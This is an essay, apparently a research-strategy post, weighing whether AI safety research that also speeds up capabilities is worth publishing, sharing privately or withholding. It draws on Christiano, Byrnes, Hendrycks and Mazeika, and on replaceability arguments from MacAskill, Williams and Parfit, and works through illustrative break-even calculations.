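The defence does help when capabilities researchers would have found the idea much sooner than safety researchers. Suppose $s$ and $g$ are both 2 per cent, a company would have found the idea within 3 months, and nobody would have applied it to safety for 18 months. The safety field then gains about 11 days of work and loses about 2. This could happen if companies would have used the method in products without publishing it, or if other people wouldn't have thought to use it for detecting deception. The balance is worse if safety researchers already have the idea and only the companies lack it.

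RLHF fits this pattern if, as Christiano believed, others would have developed it once it mattered commercially. Safety researchers would then have had some years to use it while $g$ was still near zero. But he acknowledged that most of the follow-up research he had planned didn't work well with models like GPT-3 and began to work only later. He had expected methods such as debate between AI systems to show interesting results with models about a hundredth the size they turned out to need. For those methods, the head start was worth much less than he had hoped, because researchers couldn't use it until bigger models arrived.

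### Withholding an idea

In *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) describes a conversation he sometimes has with other safety researchers. They ask how he thinks future AI will work, and he won't discuss some parts of it. He tells them that his opinions on those parts are either wrong or dangerous to share, since correct ones might substantially speed up the development of powerful AI. They protest that they work on safety too and that the answer would help them.

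Byrnes still refuses. He thinks these researchers are trying to start too early on work that depends on knowing how powerful AI will be built. He wants them to follow the rule he proposed, described earlier, and wait until somebody else publishes that information.

If others are sure to find an idea, then by the inequality above, the gain from withholding it shrinks as much as the loss. Withholding loses little only if the people who wait have something nearly as useful to do. Suppose an idea would make 20 safety researchers 10 per cent more productive, and their next-best project would make them 8 per cent more productive. Waiting then loses them the equivalent of 0.4 researcher-years for each year of delay. If publishing the idea would speed up capabilities by 2 per cent, a field of 1,000 people would lose 20 researcher-years for each year the idea could have been withheld. In that case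 Byrnes is clearly right, whether the delay is one year or five.

Waiting is riskier when the safety work takes a long time. If it needs three years and somebody publishes the idea only two years before powerful AI, those who waited can't finish in time. Sharing the idea with a few people who have committed to keeping it secret would let them start earlier. Byrnes doesn't claim to have a reliable method for such decisions. In his reply to 307th, he says he publishes some ideas and withholds others, finds it stressful, and will never know whether he was right. He still thinks deciding case by case is far better than a blanket policy.

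Secrecy has a different effect when a company practises it, because the company can still use the idea. A researcher who tells only her employer keeps the method from its rivals but gives it to people who train frontier models. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a post on the AI Futures blog, argues against this kind of secrecy. Its author used to think openness would cause a dangerous race, but now believes the race is to a significant extent happening anyway. If so, a company's secrecy gains less time than it once might have. This has little bearing on a lone researcher who shows her notes to no one.

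### Refusing to work on AI

In *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, the LessWrong author 307th objects to a broader kind of restraint, "individual withdrawal". Some people who worry about AI refuse jobs in capabilities research. Others avoid publishing alignment research, investing in AI companies or building applications. 307th argues that, unlike a law, individual withdrawal can't stop AI development, because it affects only people who already worry about the risk.

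According to 307th, withdrawing from capabilities work does a lot of damage. Companies whose leaders care about AI risk hire alignment researchers, but there are already more qualified applicants than jobs. Researchers outside the companies have less computing power and worse access to the best models, and the people who build those models are less likely to read their work. Withdrawal also reduces influence over policy. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on AI risk got much of its force from prominent signatories, many of whom had become prominent by advancing AI. If everyone who worried about AI left the field, 307th argues, politicians would hear only from people in the field who saw no danger.

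307th leaves readers to estimate how much time withdrawal gains, which we can do using the earlier figures. Suppose 100 people turn down jobs as average capabilities researchers for a year, and companies fill 80 of the posts with equally good people. At 26 minutes for each missing researcher-year, their withdrawal delays powerful AI by 8.8 hours. That delay is worth one researcher-year to the safety field, or less than four days of work for each person who withdrew. If two of them would each have added a full year of safety work inside those companies, withdrawal did more harm than good.

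Quitting safety research achieves even less. A safety researcher who quits because her work adds a tenth of an average capabilities researcher's output saves the field about 1.8 researcher-days a year and gives up 365. She could justify quitting only if she believed that her safety work was nearly worthless, or that she might find something with an unusually large effect on capabilities. In the second case, she could keep working and decide what to publish once she knows what she has found.

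Byrnes agreed in his reply that many of these drawbacks are real, but not that they are always decisive. He said that companies with fewer safety-minded staff would also make slightly slower progress, and he doubted that alignment researchers need access to the newest models as much as others say. He advised anyone who joins OpenAI hoping to improve it from inside to keep checking what she actually works on, whether she argues for the safety measures she meant to argue for, and whether her colleagues are changing her views in ways she wouldn't endorse.

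307th answered that people would do more good if they stopped thinking about timelines and asked only how to reduce the risk. Byrnes thought this was a really bad plan, because some actions speed up AI massively for a tiny benefit, and people who ignore timelines won't notice which ones. The estimates suggest that 307th's advice works for ordinary jobs, but that Byrnes was right to reject it as a general rule. The estimated loss from one more engineer is about 18 researcher-days a year, while the loss from founding a large company might be 100 researcher-years.

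### Improving safety relative to capabilities

Most researchers can't estimate $g$ or $D$ with any confidence, but Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, propose a test that doesn't require those estimates. They call gains in general capabilities that come as a side effect of safety research *capabilities externalities*. In their test, a researcher measures how far her method improves a safety goal and how it affects general capabilities, using stand-ins such as accuracy at classifying ordinary images or scores in Atari games. Her work helps if it improves the balance between the two. A more cautious researcher would choose methods that leave general capabilities almost unchanged.

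Anomaly detection is the ability to notice inputs unlike those a model was trained on. More accurate image classifiers are usually better at it, so a researcher can raise her safety score just by building a more accurate classifier, but that makes the classifier no safer than ordinary progress would have. Some methods, however, detect more anomalies at the same accuracy. Accuracy alone also has a limit, because even if the trend continued to a perfect classifier, its detection score would be only about 88 per cent.

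Some popular kinds of safety research do poorly on this test. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that people prefer smarter models, so training a model on human preferences over many tasks tends to make it more capable. They also divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (having the right degree of confidence) and honesty. Greater accuracy makes a model more capable, so they recommend working on calibration and honesty instead.

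Some people object that researchers need more capable models to study long-term risks. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected safety problems don't require them, and that the rest of the field will supply better models anyway. They are also sceptical of companies that want to build powerful AI first on the grounds that their own motives are the purest. Such a company might not keep its lead, and the money it spends might reduce more risk if it went to safety research.

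Christiano objected to this approach in a forum exchange with Hendrycks after ChatGPT's release. Unreliable models are a major obstacle to selling AI, so any robustness research that works in practice will make products more valuable, as will work that stops models from confidently stating falsehoods. Avoiding all such work, he argued, would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety for small delays.

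Hendrycks answered that by capabilities he meant very general abilities such as reasoning, planning and prediction, not everything with commercial value. Training a classifier to resist deliberately misleading images usually makes it slightly worse on ordinary ones, so this work passes his test even if customers want it. This answers part of the objection, but a safer product can still bring in revenue that pays for more chips, an effect that accuracy scores don't measure.

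There is also a problem with using a ratio. Christiano compared a project that yields 1 unit of safety and no capabilities with one that takes the same effort and yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities. The ratio favours the one with no capabilities. Christiano preferred the other, and thought people should subtract the harm from the benefit:

$$\text{net benefit} = \text{safety gain} - X \times \text{speed-up},$$

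where $X$ is the amount of safety that one unit of speed-up is worth. His preferred project wins unless $X$ is more than 9. The break-even calculation is one way to estimate $X$.

He also guessed that if a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, they would speed up AI by less than 1 per cent. If so, caution could prevent only that much speed-up. Speeding up AI by 1 per cent would take away 1 per cent of the safety field's working time, or about 2.6 per cent if the field grows to 2,600 people and the lost days come at the end. If avoiding externalities makes safety researchers even 5 per cent less productive, the field would lose more safety work than the policy could save.

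Hendrycks disagreed that the effect is so small. He held that OpenAI's alignment team, through InstructGPT, had brought ChatGPT about far earlier and drawn many billions of dollars into AI. If ChatGPT's release sped up AI by 1 to 4 weeks, as Christiano estimated, today's safety field would lose 2 to 8 per cent of a year's work. With Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks, it would lose 15 to 31 per cent. If even one project in a decade has an effect near the top of that range, most of the harm comes from a few projects, and a rule for everyone would apply mostly to harmless ones.

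Hendrycks had a better argument for a strict rule. He agreed that the balance between safety and capabilities is what matters, but he doubted that people could judge it fairly, because companies profit from capable models and researchers like to believe that their work does good. Aiming for almost no effect on capabilities would protect them from that bias. This argument makes sense for a team whose employer will sell the result, but it is less convincing for an academic with nothing to sell, who has little temptation to misjudge the balance and would give up useful research by following the rule.

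Christiano thought critics should object to companies that deliberately create hype, not to research that makes models more useful. He cited Anthropic's use of its unreleased early assistant for research as an example of good behaviour. He was more sympathetic to people who oppose building larger models just to study their dangers sooner. Most early discoveries with a larger model are easy, and safety researchers can make them just as well a year later, when somebody else has built it.

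### What the researcher can do

The researcher in the opening example had a method that made models follow instructions more faithfully and write better code. Before she began, the figure for steady work applied, and it favours going ahead unless she expects an extraordinary by-product. Now that she has the method, she needs $s$, $g$ and the delays.

Suppose others would find her method in six months, and publishing it now would make all 1,000 safety researchers 3 per cent more productive until then. She could also share it privately with 50 people whose work it would help by 10 per cent, with a one-in-ten chance that it leaks immediately. Or she could take a little time to change the method so that it keeps two-thirds of the safety gain but only a fifth of the capability gain. The table gives the net benefit of each option in researcher-days, to the nearest hundred, for two values of $g$.

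| Choice | $g$ = 1% | $g$ = 5% | Estimates that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +3,700 | −3,700 | many safety researchers would benefit, and $s$ is larger than $g$ |
| Publish in three months | +1,800 | −1,800 | safeguards or better evidence will be ready by then |
| Share privately | +1,200 | +500 | a few people get much of the benefit, and leaks are unlikely |
| Change the method, then publish | +3,300 | +1,800 | the safety gain doesn't depend on the capability gain |
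| Wait until others publish | 0 | 0 | $g$ is larger than $s$, and no safer version exists |

A fixed delay is never the best choice in this table. It halves both the benefit and the harm, so its result always falls between those of publishing now and waiting for others. It makes sense only if something useful happens in the meantime. For example, she might spend the three months finding out whether $g$ is closer to 1 or 5 per cent, which is valuable if the answer would change her decision.

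Changing the method could keep the safety gain and reduce the speed-up, but it may not be possible. If models deceive users less often and write better code because they follow instructions more closely, the researcher can't keep one effect and drop the other. She could at least use Hendrycks and Mazeika's two measurements to check whether she has separated them.

Whether the private option is worthwhile depends heavily on the chance of a leak. At $g$ = 5 per cent, it stops being worthwhile if that chance rises above one in five. Fifty people with friends at every frontier company may not keep a secret for six months, so she might do better to tell only ten people.

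### Responsibility when others would act

All of these calculations judge an action by the difference it makes. William MacAskill applied this idea to careers in his 2014 paper *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. Someone who takes a job at a charity often displaces an applicant who would have done nearly as much good. Someone who takes a well-paid job and donates much of the salary gives a charity money it probably would not have received otherwise. By the same reasoning, a person who takes a harmful job adds less harm if another applicant would have done it just as well.

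Replaceability matters for safety jobs too. If 307th is right that qualified people outnumber the jobs, and the runner-up would have done 80 per cent as well and finds no other safety work, a new safety researcher adds only 73 researcher-days a year. Her break-even point then falls from 8.8 hours to less than 2.

Replaceability can mislead in either case, because employers don't have a fixed number of posts. In 2015, 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, said that replaceability mattered less than it had previously suggested. When one more good applicant appears, an employer may hire an extra person, and any applicant who loses out may do useful work elsewhere. Frontier AI companies are growing fast and probably hire most of the excellent researchers they can find. A researcher who turns one down may therefore reduce its workforce by nearly one person. Even then, her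 effect is at most 26 minutes a year, the figure for an average researcher, unless she is far better than average.

Many philosophers deny that responsibility shrinks in this way. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job, and if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. If only consequences count, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions. A researcher who holds this view might refuse to make frontier models more capable even if her refusal delayed them by only a few minutes.

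Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither shooter changes whether he dies, but it would be absurd to say that neither did anything wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. On this view, neither of the two safety teams in the earlier example, a month apart on the same method, can excuse itself by pointing to the other.

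This doesn't show that either team acted wrongly. Being shot doesn't benefit the victim, but the two teams' method might make AI safer, and a team that is responsible for the joint speed-up can also take some credit for the joint safety gain. Intention may also matter, because on many ethical views a harm is easier to justify if it is a side effect of useful work than if it is intended. The speed-up would then be easier to justify for an alignment researcher whose method happens to improve coding than for an engineer whose job is to improve it.

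MacAskill himself has not treated replaceability as a general excuse. In 2017 he and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours advised against seriously harmful careers in the vast majority of cases, even when the overall benefits seem larger than the harm. One reason for caution is that people easily overestimate the good they will do later. Another is that, as Byrnes observed, someone who builds powerful AI on weekdays and spends weekends publicly urging everyone to stop can seem hypocritical. If people stop listening to her, that could harm safety much more than the 18 researcher-days she takes from the field each year.
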